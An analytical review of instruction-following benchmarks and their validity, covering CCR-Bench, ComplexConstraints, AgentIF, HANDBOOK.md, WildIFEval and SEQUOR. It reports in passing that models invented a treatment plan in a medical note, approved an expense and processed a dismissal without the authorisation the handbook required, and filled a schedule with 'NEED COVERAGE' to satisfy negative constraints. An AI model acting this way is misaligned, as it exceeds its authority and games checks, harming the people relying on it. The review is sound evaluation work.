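The third part has 40 items drawn from the logs of a medical service. In one, the model must write a ward-round note in JSON with four fields: the patient's account, the examination, the assessment and the plan. The note may contain only what came up in the conversation, and the model has to write "none at present" if there was no assessment or plan. The patient, who is recovering from thyroid cancer surgery, mostly talks about feeling nervous and wanting fruit and more exercise. In the expert's reference answer, the first field is filled in and the other three contain "none at present". Gemini 2.5 Pro added a two-point assessment and a five-point treatment plan of its own. A checker that looked only for valid JSON with four completed fields would have passed this answer.

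Only these 40 items come directly from real use, although the paper's abstract describes all the samples as derived from real industrial scenarios.

### Results on 2025 models

Xue and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and ran one, Qwen3-32B, both with and without thinking. The table gives percentages. For workflows, a whole task counts only if the model carried it out exactly as specified. The share of steps counts each correct tool call or, in the abstract tasks, each correct node or match.

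| Model | Content and format: whole prompts | Single constraints | Workflows: whole tasks | Steps | Medical: whole prompts | Single constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.4 | 75.8 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 41.5 | 81.7 |
| o3-mini | 16.6 | 75.5 | 51.4 | 76.8 | 24.2 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8 | 78.3 | 40.0 | 64.4 | 31.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 12.2 | 71.8 | 38.6 | 69.3 | 15.2 | 61.0 |
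| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 9.4 | 67.2 | 38.6 | 65.7 | 24.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 8.9 | 65.1 | 15.7 | 43.8 | 15.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 80.0 | 13.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7 | 70.4 | 30.0 | 56.2 | 10.2 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.1 | 63.1 | 32.9 | 63.1 | 8.0 | 55.8 |

The best prompt-level rates were 16.6% for content and format, 70.0% for workflows and 41.5% for the medical items. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in two parts and last in the third.

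Qwen3-32B's score on workflows more than doubled with thinking. GPT-4.1 came second without it, though, so Xue and colleagues overstate the case when they describe models without thinking as nearly incapable of these tasks. Thinking sometimes lowered performance. The rate at which Qwen3-32B met the requirements for recording a patient's family history fell from 98.6% to 28.6% with thinking, although these figures seem to rest on only seven records.

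All the models did worse on the 19 business workflows with a hidden sub-procedure than on the 36 without one. They also did worse on the 14 that required an unlisted tool call than on the other 41, and scores fell as the chains of calls got longer. Xue and colleagues report each comparison separately, so the tasks with sub-procedures may be harder simply because they need more calls. Scores also varied widely by setting, with GPT-4.1 completing nine of the ten flight bookings but only three of the ten printer tasks.

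### Is the difficulty more than the sum of its parts?

Xue and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks wrongly treat complexity as a sum of separate constraints. The scores on the 64 content-format prompts seem to support this. DeepSeek-R1 met 78.3% of the individual constraints, and no prompt has more than six. If every constraint were equally hard and failures were independent, R1 would fully satisfy at least $0.783^6$, or 23%, of the prompts, but it satisfied only 15.8%.

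However, one constraint that models regularly fail can produce the same gap, because unequal rates lower the product, as in ManyIFEval. In CCR-Bench, the obvious candidate is the word limit. R1 met word limits only 21.5% of the time but met every other type of constraint at least 79% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro met them 5.8% of the time, and o3-mini, which did best, met them only 30.3% of the time.

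The paper doesn't state how many prompts have a word limit. But its rates for single types of constraint and for whole groups of types fit together only if about 63 of the 64 prompts have one, with an average of about five constraints per prompt. A typical prompt then has one word limit and four other constraints. For R1, those four must have an average rate of 92.5% to bring the overall average to 78.3%, so the predicted prompt-level rate is

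$$0.215 \times 0.925^4 \approx 15.7\%$$

which almost exactly matches the actual 15.8%. The table repeats the calculation for five models, in percent, next to a prediction that treats all five constraints as equally hard.

| Model | Word limits met | Predicted, equal rates | Predicted, word limit separate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.5 | 29.4 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| o3-mini | 30.3 | 24.5 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
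| GPT-4.1 | 17.7 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 |

Giving the word limit its own rate accounts for all of the loss, and most of the models pass more prompts than predicted. It also explains why Gemini came last despite doing well on nearly everything except length.

Entanglement could still be why models miss the word limits. Xue and colleagues blame it for the low scores on format constraints in general, and a limit is harder to meet in an answer that also has to analyse causes and compare options. But models may simply be bad at controlling length. Xue and colleagues could have tested this by giving the same models the same requests and word limits without the other constraints, but they didn't.

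The grading may also be at fault. Xue and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-235B, together with rules, and averaged ten assessments of each answer. They don't say whether the model or the rules counted the words. Gemini's 5.8% is about 3.7 of 63 prompts, but a program that checked the same answers ten times would get the same whole number each time. Unless they generated new answers for each assessment, the language model must have judged at least some of the lengths, and its judgments must have varied.

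### Small samples and reused models

With so few items, chance has a large effect on the scores. The usual 95% margin for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ items is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 9 points for o3-mini's 16.6% on 64 prompts and 15 points for Gemini's 41.5% on 40 medical items. Repeating each assessment ten times reduces the noise in the judge's scores but not this error, which comes from the choice of items. R1 trails o3-mini on the content-format prompts by 0.8 points, or half a prompt. Gemini's lead over GPT-4.1 on the medical items is large enough to be real, but most of the ranking between them is uncertain.

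Several of the tested models also helped build or run the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the constraints into the first 64 requests, a version of DeepSeek-V3 rated the original requests for quality and difficulty, and QwQ-32B played the customer in the workflows. The judge belongs to the same family as three of the tested models. A model could have an advantage on prompts it wrote, though Gemini's last place suggests that any advantage was small. The paper has no results for the flagship models of late 2026.

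### ComplexConstraints

In 2026, Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI laboratories, released ComplexConstraints, a benchmark of entangled requests. The company has a commercial interest in it, because a benchmark that models fail, together with a training set that raises their scores, is good advertising for expert-written data.

The benchmark has 75 prompts written by people who do the work in question, such as restaurant managers, teachers and film producers. An LLM judge checks the answers against 1,559 rubric items, or about 21 per prompt. Besides plain requirements such as a budget, the prompts contain five types of constraint:

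- Conditional constraints apply only in certain circumstances, like the refund rule above.
- Planning constraints require one arrangement that satisfies everything at once, such as a film schedule that fits five actors' availability, daylight and equipment rental.
- Multistep constraints need the result of an earlier step. To work out a reimbursement, for example, the model has to convert the currency before it applies the daily cap.
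- Negative constraints rule something out, such as naming sick crew members in a memo.
- Implicit constraints are requirements that a competent professional would recognise without being told.

In one prompt, a team of six has £3,000 to furnish an office. Only the boss may exceed an individual budget of £500, standing desks have priority, one employee has a medical need, and desk plants don't count towards individual budgets. If the boss is one of the six and the other five spend their full budgets, only £500 is left for the boss and the plants. A more expensive desk for one person can therefore force changes to other purchases. The answer must also be an email to the boss with prices and totals, so an arithmetic error would make the email wrong too.

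Surge AI's report at the launch that the top models scored under 40% is out of date. *Complex Constraints*, a page by the software vendor Nanonets, reproduces Surge AI's ranking from 3 June 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 40.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 (38.7%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (34.9%). The later leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page has Gemini 4 Hydrogen first at 73.7% and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.2% in a slightly earlier Surge AI ranking. With 75 prompts, the gaps between the leaders could be due to chance, but the rise since June is far too large for that.

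The leaderboard doesn't explain how it calculates the score, but it is probably a prompt-level pass rate, as Nanonets labels it. Some models scored 0.0% in June, and even a weak model would meet some of the single items. If the 21 items in each prompt were independent, a model would need to meet about 96% of them to pass 40% of the prompts, and about 98.5% to pass 74%. The large jump in the headline score could therefore reflect a modest gain on each item. Either way, the best models of late 2026 can handle most of these deliberately hard requests.

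### Does practice on entangled requests carry over?

Surge AI also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in an experiment detailed in its second post. The company wrote 1,000 more prompts in the same way, with a median of 19 rubric items each, and used 90% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. An LLM judge marked each item as met or not, and the reward was the share of items met.

On the remaining prompts, the model's constraint-level pass rate rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as Qwen3-235B, a model roughly 60 times its size. It also improved on two benchmarks it had not trained on. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the answer met every criterion.

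| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| AdvancedIF, single requests | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, conversations | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |

MultiChallenge is a public test of long conversations, whereas every training prompt was a single request. In one conversation, the user starts by asking for answers of at most three sentences, then eight turns later asks for a complete guide to photographing the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in all four attempts, while the trained model kept to three each time.

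In another example, the model had to fill in a restaurant schedule. Before training, it entered "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift. That answer would satisfy every negative constraint, since no one can be assigned the wrong job if no one is scheduled, and would fail only the items that require someone to be there. After training, the model produced a full schedule and used the label only for shifts that were impossible to staff.

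The gains are too large to be chance, at least on AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts. But the experiment doesn't show that entanglement caused them. Surge AI argues that a model can learn simple constraints, such as avoiding commas, as reflexes, whereas entangled ones force it to keep track of many requirements. To test that, Surge AI would have had to train a second copy of the model on 1,000 prompts with simple, separate constraints and the same kind of reward. Without that comparison, long rubrics, well-written prompts or reinforcement learning in general could explain the gains equally well. Surge AI also helped Meta build AdvancedIF, so the benchmark's rubrics may resemble those in the training set.

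### Prompts from working agents

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar. An agent's system prompt can be long because it has to describe the tools and the rules for using them. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents. Forty came from GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and ten from industrial systems in use. GPT-4o generated about 20 user requests for each agent, which annotators rewrote to resemble real ones.

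The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Some constraints concern tools, such as a ban on internet access or the required form of a function's inputs. Programs check the simple constraints, and GPT-4o judges most of the others. For the rest, GPT-4o picks out the relevant part of an answer and a program checks it. Conditional constraints count only if their condition is met.

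Among the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, o1-mini met the largest share of individual constraints (59.8%), and QwQ-32B fully satisfied the largest share of instructions (27.2%). The table shows the percentage of constraints of each type that four of the models met. The first three columns group constraints by how the prompt expresses them. Tool constraints are a category in a separate grouping by subject.

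| Model | Stated outright | Conditional | Implied by an example | Tool constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 43.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 87.0 | 44.4 |

Models scored lowest on conditional constraints, as weaker models did on ComplexBench's Selection prompts. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, removed the condition and told the models to follow the rule outright. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which they attribute to the models wrongly deciding whether the condition applied. In many of the remaining cases, the rule itself was the problem. The 30% figure may be too high, because a model that follows a rule inconsistently will succeed on some second attempts whatever the wording, and Qi and colleagues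 report no control in which the condition stayed in place.

About a quarter of the instructions contain meta constraints, which are constraints on other constraints. One might set which of two rules takes priority, or require the model to follow only one of several listed rules. Meta constraints are entangled with the other rules by design, because they determine what those rules require. Models did worst when they had to select one rule and ignore the others.

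AgentIF also shows why comparing constraint-level and prompt-level rates isn't enough to reveal entanglement. If o1-mini met each of 11.9 constraints independently at a rate of 59.8%, it would fully satisfy about 0.2% of the instructions. It satisfied 26.9%, over a hundred times more than predicted, whereas R1 passed fewer prompts on CCR-Bench than equal, independent rates predict. The AgentIF result is probably higher because some instructions are far shorter than others, conditions that don't apply aren't counted, and one unusable answer can fail many constraints at once. These reasons have little to do with how the constraints combine. On instructions longer than 6,000 words, almost no answer met every constraint.

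Breaking a rule in a system prompt can also make otherwise good work worthless. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of models for coding agents, reports that during reinforcement learning without specific training in following instructions, the model earned no reward in over half of the agent tasks. It had broken a rule in the system message, so its code was never evaluated. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, puts rules that agents are known to break in system prompts and pairs them with user requests that tempt the agent to break them.

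### Company handbooks

The most demanding of these tests replaces the system prompt with a company handbook. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, gives an agent a simulated workplace with files, email, a chat service and other tools, plus a short request such as handling today's emails according to the handbook. Experts adapted ten base handbooks from real policies. Each of the 65 tasks uses its own variant of 20 to 124 pages, with changed thresholds and names, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. In τ-bench, an earlier test of customer service agents, the policy is only a few pages long and is the same for every task in a domain.

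Programs check all 824 criteria. Of these, 28% concern things the agent must not do, such as changing anything unrelated to the task. In one task, the agent has to schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events, and the calendar must contain exactly 286 at the end.

Many of the rules have the same structure as the refund rule. In a finance task that Surge AI describes, expenses over $5,000 need a manager's approval in a certain chat channel. A $7,500 expense has an approval there, but the junior analyst who spent the money posted it. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's profile, then mistook him for the finance controller and cleared the expense. In another task, a vice president orders an immediate dismissal by email, although the handbook requires written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 processed the dismissal in all three trials, in one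 of them after searching for the authorisation and finding none.

The best of the 30 model configurations in the paper, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores, so many of their failed attempts missed only one. On Surge AI's later leaderboard, Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 are tied for first at 52.3%. The benchmark doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from entangled rules and how much comes from having to find the rules in a long document and remember them over about 30 tool calls.

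### Implicit constraints

A restaurant manager who asks for a staff schedule may mention that some employees follow religious dietary rules. Surge AI expects the model to keep those employees away from preparing pork without being told. Other benchmarks use the word "implicit" for requirements that leave less room for opinion. Yang and colleagues replace part of a stated constraint with a fact the model must recall, such as the countries that border Portugal, or a sum it must work out. CCR-Bench omits a step that the workflow requires. In AgentIF, a prompt implies a format by giving an example of it. Models met these example-based constraints more often than those stated outright, so leaving a constraint unstated doesn't necessarily make it harder to meet.

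Implicit constraints like those Surge AI describes are harder to grade because somebody has to decide what the user would have wanted. In an example from the company's post on training, a user asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions, which gives the wrong result for ".jpeg" and ".c". Surge AI wants a rubric to reward the answer that takes everything after the final dot, even though that breaks the explicit instruction. Under IFEval's approach, a program that checked for three characters would fail this more useful answer.

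To make such judgements repeatable, Surge AI's rubric writers mark a sample answer by hand and check that the LLM judge agrees. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the judge's verdict changes too. This catches ambiguous wording, but the judge can agree perfectly with the rubric writer on a requirement that other professionals would dispute. For example, a manager might prefer to ask employees before taking them off a task because of their religion.

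## Realistic contexts: what people ask for and how well tests cover it

The handbook tasks are both hard and similar to real office work, but a test can have one property without the other. ComplexIF's request for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z is very hard, but hardly anyone would send it. "Write a 100 words summary explaining computer science, considering high school student" is easy, and it comes from a log of real chats. Xue and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for lacking both complexity and realism, and these two criticisms need separate evidence.

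### Coverage as a sampling question

Coverage is how well a benchmark's items represent a stated population of real uses. To assess it, researchers have to say which users they mean, what those users ask for, and in what proportions. For example, a benchmark could cover the messages that the public sends to a chatbot well but include nothing like the system prompts that companies write for their agents.

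Suppose real uses fall into groups, where group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of all requests and a model passes a share $p_k$ of that group. Its pass rate in real use is

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

A benchmark that mixes the groups in different shares $v_k$ reports $\sum_k v_k\,p_k$ instead. For example, model A might pass 95% of simple requests and 40% of multistep ones, while model B passes 90% and 60%. If one real request in ten has several steps, A does better for users, at 89.5% against 87%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind, B does better, at 75% against 67.5%. The wrong proportions can therefore change the ranking as well as the scores. In IFHierBench, GPT-5.5's score rose from 53.7% to about 73% after reweighting to match the nesting depths in real developers' prompts.

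### Construct and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Someone who reads a score of 95 on IFEval as "this model follows instructions" relies on the test's construct validity. One of its components is content validity, which a test has if its items represent all the important aspects of the ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) cites a related statistical condition: items should at least form a representative sample of a population.

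A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two as the core of construct validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* says two independently built tests of one ability should correlate strongly.

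Ecological validity is the extent to which results carry over to real-world settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the content a model receives, the task it performs and the context of the exchange. A benchmark can use real messages as content and still get the context wrong. Most benchmarks query models through an API, the connection that programs use, whereas most people type into a chat website.

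To measure the effect of that difference, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the API and the chat products to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in spring 2026. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, averaged over nine benchmarks. They could match the models only approximately, because companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in a chat. None of the nine benchmarks tests instruction following, so it is unknown whether IFEval scores would show a similar gap. A gap is plausible, though, because chat products add hidden system prompts, which may have their own rules about style and format.

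*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, with 29 experts reading the papers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 17.1% drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The paper illustrates the risk of relying on such data with a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

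About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. These figures describe benchmarks in general, not instruction-following ones, and pairs of reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. But they show that weak sampling is common across the field. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that many standard benchmarks bear little resemblance to professional work, and describes GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, as a step forward.

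### What chatbot users ask for

Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *WILDIFEVAL*, built a benchmark from requests that people had really made. Their source was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations from 2023, largely from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. They selected the requests in three steps:

1. They took the first message of each conversation and removed code, toxic language and anything not in English.
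2. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, judged whether each message asked for a text with constraints. They kept the 10% for which it was most certain.
3. GPT-4o split each remaining request into a list of constraints. They dropped the few requests with more than eight.

The result is 7,523 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each. Another language model sorted the constraints into eight classes. The last column of the table is a rough judgment, based on the definitions, of whether a short program could check them.

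| Class | What the user specifies | Could a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | Things the answer must contain or leave out | Exact words yes, ideas no |
| Focus or emphasis | Topics that should get the most attention | Rarely |
| Style and tone | Formality, mood or manner of expression | Rarely |
| Persona and role | A character or kind of expert to imitate | Rarely |
| Format and structure | Bullet points, tables or another layout | Usually |
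| Length | Limits on words, characters or similar units | Usually |
| Quality | Coherence, accuracy or clarity | Rarely |
| Editing | What to change or keep in an existing text | Sometimes |

The two most common classes of constraint are "include or avoid" and "focus or emphasis", both about content. IFEval tests the first only through exact keywords and doesn't test the second. IFBench has a similar limitation. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints users set are hard to check, and that the verifiable ones in their benchmark can seem contrived.

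Constraints in real requests can also apply to different parts of the output. One sample request in the instructions for Lior and colleagues' filter asks for headlines for holiday rentals in five cities, placed in a table next to their cities. Each headline must have four to six words, at least half of which must alliterate, and no headline may repeat a word from another. Some of these constraints apply to one headline, some to the whole table, and one compares the headlines with each other. But WildIFEval turns every request into a flat list before scoring, so its results don't show how common such structure is or whether it causes failures.

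### Results on real requests

Lior and colleagues tested 14 models, none of which was a flagship in late 2026. DeepSeek-V3 did best, meeting every constraint in roughly 70% of the requests. If failures were independent, a model that met 90% of single constraints would score about $0.9^{3.25}$, or 71%. DeepSeek-V3 was also the judge, but three other judges also ranked it first on a sample of 500 requests.

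Models had the most trouble with length, especially exact counts such as a 300-word script. This supports IFEval's use of length constraints, because people do set word limits and these models often missed them. Models did best on focus or emphasis, the kind of content constraint that IFEval leaves out.

In WildIFEval, the prompt-level pass rate fell as requests contained more constraints, but the share of individual constraints met stayed about the same. ManyIFEval found that this share falls when researchers add constraints to the same task. The results may differ because users choose constraints that fit together, whereas ManyIFEval combines them at random. They may also differ because WildIFEval compares different requests at each constraint count, and longer lists may contain a larger share of the easier content constraints.

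Realistic requests also make failures harder to interpret. Some requests in WildIFEval require knowledge of Dungeons & Dragons spells or a particular exam's syllabus. A model that gets the spells wrong may still have understood the instruction. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such background knowledge separately, so that a lack of it doesn't count as a failure of the ability being measured.

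### What the selection leaves out

WildIFEval can't be used to estimate how often people set constraints. Lior and colleagues kept the most clearly constrained 10% of messages, and they would have kept 10% whether constraints were rare or common. Their filter also used phrases such as "make sure to" and "avoid mentioning", which favours users who spell out their requirements. It excluded requests that would need a follow-up question, and because only first messages qualified, the dataset leaves out constraints that people added later.

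The selection therefore affects any estimate of how well a model serves ordinary users. Suppose a model satisfies 70% of the clearly constrained requests and 95% of all others. Its overall rate is 92.5% if the clearly constrained requests make up a tenth of real use, but 82.5% if they make up half. WildIFEval can measure the model's success rate on the clearly constrained requests, but not its rate on the others or how common each kind is in real use.

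The users may be unusual too. Lior and colleagues noticed that some of the requests with the most constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying things it shouldn't. A benchmark that favours requests with many constraints will include more of these attempts than a random sample of messages would.

*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) introduced RealInstruct, an earlier set of real requests whose 302 test items average 3.5 constraints. WildIFEval's average is similar, at 3.25, but the two figures aren't independent because Lior and colleagues adapted the DeCRIM paper's instructions for finding and splitting constraints. Those instructions count parts of the task itself as constraints. In one of their examples, a user wants a blog post that answers a list of questions about toasters, and each topic becomes a constraint. The averages therefore aren't comparable with IFEval's 1.54,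 which covers only explicit rules about the answer.

### Are most constraints objectively checkable?

Developers have different needs from chatbot users, because a program often has to read the model's output. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, surveyed 51 people at a large technology company in autumn 2023, most of them software engineers. They asked each person for three situations where constraining a model's output would be necessary or helpful, and collected 134 use cases.

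Liu and colleagues don't report that over 80% of the constraints in prompts are objectively checkable, although a later paper credits their survey with this finding. Such a finding would count against the critique, since IFEval's checkable constraints would then resemble most of what developers ask for.

The number probably comes from their table of use cases. They call constraints on structure, fixed choices and length "low-level", and those on meaning, style and truthfulness "high-level". The low-level rows are:

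| Low-level constraint | Share of use cases (%) |
|---|---|
| A standard or custom format | 26.1 |
| Valid JSON, often with specified keys | 16.4 |
| A choice from a fixed list | 23.9 |
| Length | 16.4 |
| Sum | 82.8 |

Between 63% and 83% of the use cases have a low-level constraint. The 82.8% sum is only an upper limit, because one use case can appear in several rows. All the rows in the full table add up to 119.3%, or 160 entries for 134 use cases. Of these entries, 111 are low-level and 49 are high-level. At most 49 use cases can be purely high-level, so at least 85 (63%) have a low-level constraint.

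Low-level constraints are also not always objectively checkable. One respondent wanted a model to mark students' answers as right, wrong or uncertain. A program can check that the output is one of those three words, but not that it is the correct one. Conversely, some high-level constraints are easy to check, such as leaving out a standard piece of HTML.

The survey also records what people said they wanted, not what they wrote in prompts. Respondents preferred to set low-level constraints through buttons and menus, and to use natural language for complex or vague ones. Liu and colleagues built a prototype of such an interface, which prevents the model from producing text that breaks the chosen format. If such tools become standard, prompts will contain fewer simple format rules, and the remaining constraints will be harder to check.

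*From Prompts to Templates* (2025) analyzed prompts in real applications and found that exclusions, or rules about what a model must not do, made up nearly half of the constraints in developers' prompt templates. In the survey, by contrast, exclusions of specific terms, items or actions appeared in only 8.2% of the use cases, though the two categories don't match exactly. Many of the exclusions in the templates are hard to check, such as "Don't try to make up an answer".

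The survey still supports a weaker defence of simple tests. Developers do need valid JSON and short outputs, and a title over YouTube's 100-character limit can't be used, however well it reads. IFHierBench likewise found that about half of the developers' prompts it examined require a specific format. These needs justify testing simple constraints, though not necessarily the ones in IFEval, such as avoiding commas.

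### Conversations of fifty turns

A user who asks for short answers at the start of a conversation usually still wants them an hour later. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep following such constraints, using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They extracted the constraints, such as a requirement that all responses be snarky, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat log that WildIFEval also draws on. A language model wrote everyday questions for 200 invented users. GPT-oss-120B judged every answer, and a turn counted as correct only if the answer met all the constraints in force.

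The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns. The average covers 11 models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the best of them.

| Condition | Average fall (%) | Fall for the best model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint from the start | 26 | 11 to 12 |
| Three constraints from the start | 38 | 25 |
| One constraint, then two more added later | 63 | 40 |
| A mixture of additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

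The paper's abstract reports the best model's drops, 11% for one constraint and 9% for the mixture, rather than the averages.

In another condition, users replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, even at turn 41, then fell again. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they seem to have trouble following one that the user gave many turns ago. Conversation length still played some part, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start.

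The largest fall in the table, 63%, partly reflects the number of constraints, since those conversations start with one and end with three. The judge's errors add to the fall. In a separate check, it accepted only 88.3% of answers that were supposed to satisfy a constraint. If its errors were independent, a perfect model would score about 88% with one constraint but only $0.883^3$, or 69%, with three. In a fairer comparison by Canaverde and colleagues, models scored lower when three constraints were added gradually than when all three were there from the start, so adding them gradually does seem to be harder.

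Ten of the 11 models have open weights, and none is a flagship model from late 2026. When a conversation became too long for a model, the software removed the oldest part of the conversation, which could include the original constraint. This removal can't explain the fall in the mixed condition, where every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

### Ending a conversation when the user gives up

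Real users eventually give up on an assistant that ignores them. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user changes topics and constraints, sometimes returns to earlier ones, and stops when its patience runs out. GPT-5 did best, with a stability score of 66.4%, 5.6 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Differences between models became clearer as conversations grew longer.

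This ending is more realistic, but it makes the later turns harder to interpret. A model reaches turn 40 only in conversations that have gone reasonably well, so its accuracy there is measured on a favourable sample. In SEQUOR, every conversation reaches turn 50, including those where the model has been failing since turn 5. The two benchmarks could therefore produce different accuracy curves for the same model.

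### Why ComplexIF found no effect of length

ComplexIF seems to contradict SEQUOR. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found no trend in the constraint-level pass rate between four and ten user turns, and models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from just before the final answer. They note that the results may differ in much longer conversations.

The shorter range alone could explain the result. If SEQUOR's average fall of 26% for one constraint were spread evenly over 49 steps, the fall between turns 4 and 10 would be only about 3%. ComplexIF has about 300 constraints at each length, too few to detect such a small change reliably.

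The benchmarks also treat earlier answers differently. In ComplexIF, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the assistant's earlier answers in advance, and the tested model adds only the final one. In SEQUOR, a model continues from its own answers. If its answer at turn 12 isn't snarky as instructed, that answer becomes an example for turn 13, and the failure may persist. ComplexIF can't detect failures that carry over this way.

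The difficulty of the constraints also matters. Many of ComplexIF's constraints are hard even on their own, such as placing a keyword at an exact position. If a model fails such a constraint right after the request, its compliance can't fall much further as the conversation continues. SEQUOR's constraints are mostly standing preferences, which leave more room for a decline.

Finally, ComplexIF's filter removed conversations that a strong model could not handle because of their length or content, so any effect of length would look smaller. Both results can therefore be right. Recent models seem to retain constraints over a few turns, but many of those in SEQUOR fail to do so over dozens.

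### How realistic are the realistic benchmarks?

Benchmarks that claim to be realistic usually have one component taken from real use, and the rest are invented. The table lists the main components of five such benchmarks.

| Benchmark | From real use | Generated, replaced or filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| WildIFEval | Opening messages with their constraints | Simple requests, code and later turns filtered out |
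| SEQUOR | Single constraints | Users, questions and combinations of constraints generated |
| EvolIF | Conversation patterns modelled on users | Topics from IFEval, constraints from earlier benchmarks or newly written |
| ComplexIF, verifiable split | Some topics | Original constraints replaced with IFBench's |
| CCR-Bench | Medical logs, some public chat requests | Constraints added by a model, workflows written by experts or programs |

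Several of these choices remove the constraints that a critic of IFEval would most want to keep. Canaverde and colleagues kept only constraints that suit almost any task, such as "Answer in at most 100 words", which excludes requirements like including a Python function. They also left out constraints on content, which WildIFEval found to be the most common kind. The remaining constraints come from real people, but they are nearly as fragmented as IFEval's because users could attach them to anything.

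ComplexIF takes its topics from user requests in earlier benchmarks, with the original constraints removed. Xu and colleagues give these topics as one reason for calling its tasks realistic, but a realistic topic doesn't make an arbitrary constraint realistic. EvolIF similarly takes its topics from IFEval's 541 prompts, without their constraints, according to *One Battle After Another*.

Simulated users have the same limitation. *Whose Personae?* (2025) warns that they may interact with a model differently from real people even when their demographics match. SEQUOR's 200 personas provide variety, but they don't show how often people hold 50-turn conversations or what constraints they would set in them.

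### Breadth without the right proportions

Zhang and colleagues report that CFBench's 1,000 Chinese prompts cover more than 200 real-life scenarios and over 50 language-processing tasks. That averages fewer than five prompts per scenario, which is enough to show variety but far too few to estimate how a model performs in any one scenario. The number of categories also doesn't show how common each one is in real use.

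CCR-Bench has a similar problem, although Xue and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for failing to cover realistic contexts systematically. The content-and-format part of CCR-Bench draws on a pool of basic requests, over 90% of which fall into four of the nine main task types (guides, inquiries, articles and creative writing). Xue and colleagues describe this pool as highly diverse, with more than 60 subject areas.

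If nine in ten real requests were of these four types, a representative sample would be as skewed as this pool, but Xue and colleagues don't compare their proportions with any record of use. Before counting the types, they also removed long prompts and near-duplicates, which tends to reduce the share of the most common requests. They then chose difficult requests with varied labels from the pool. This is a reasonable way to find diverse, hard cases, but the pass rate on them doesn't estimate performance in any particular workplace.

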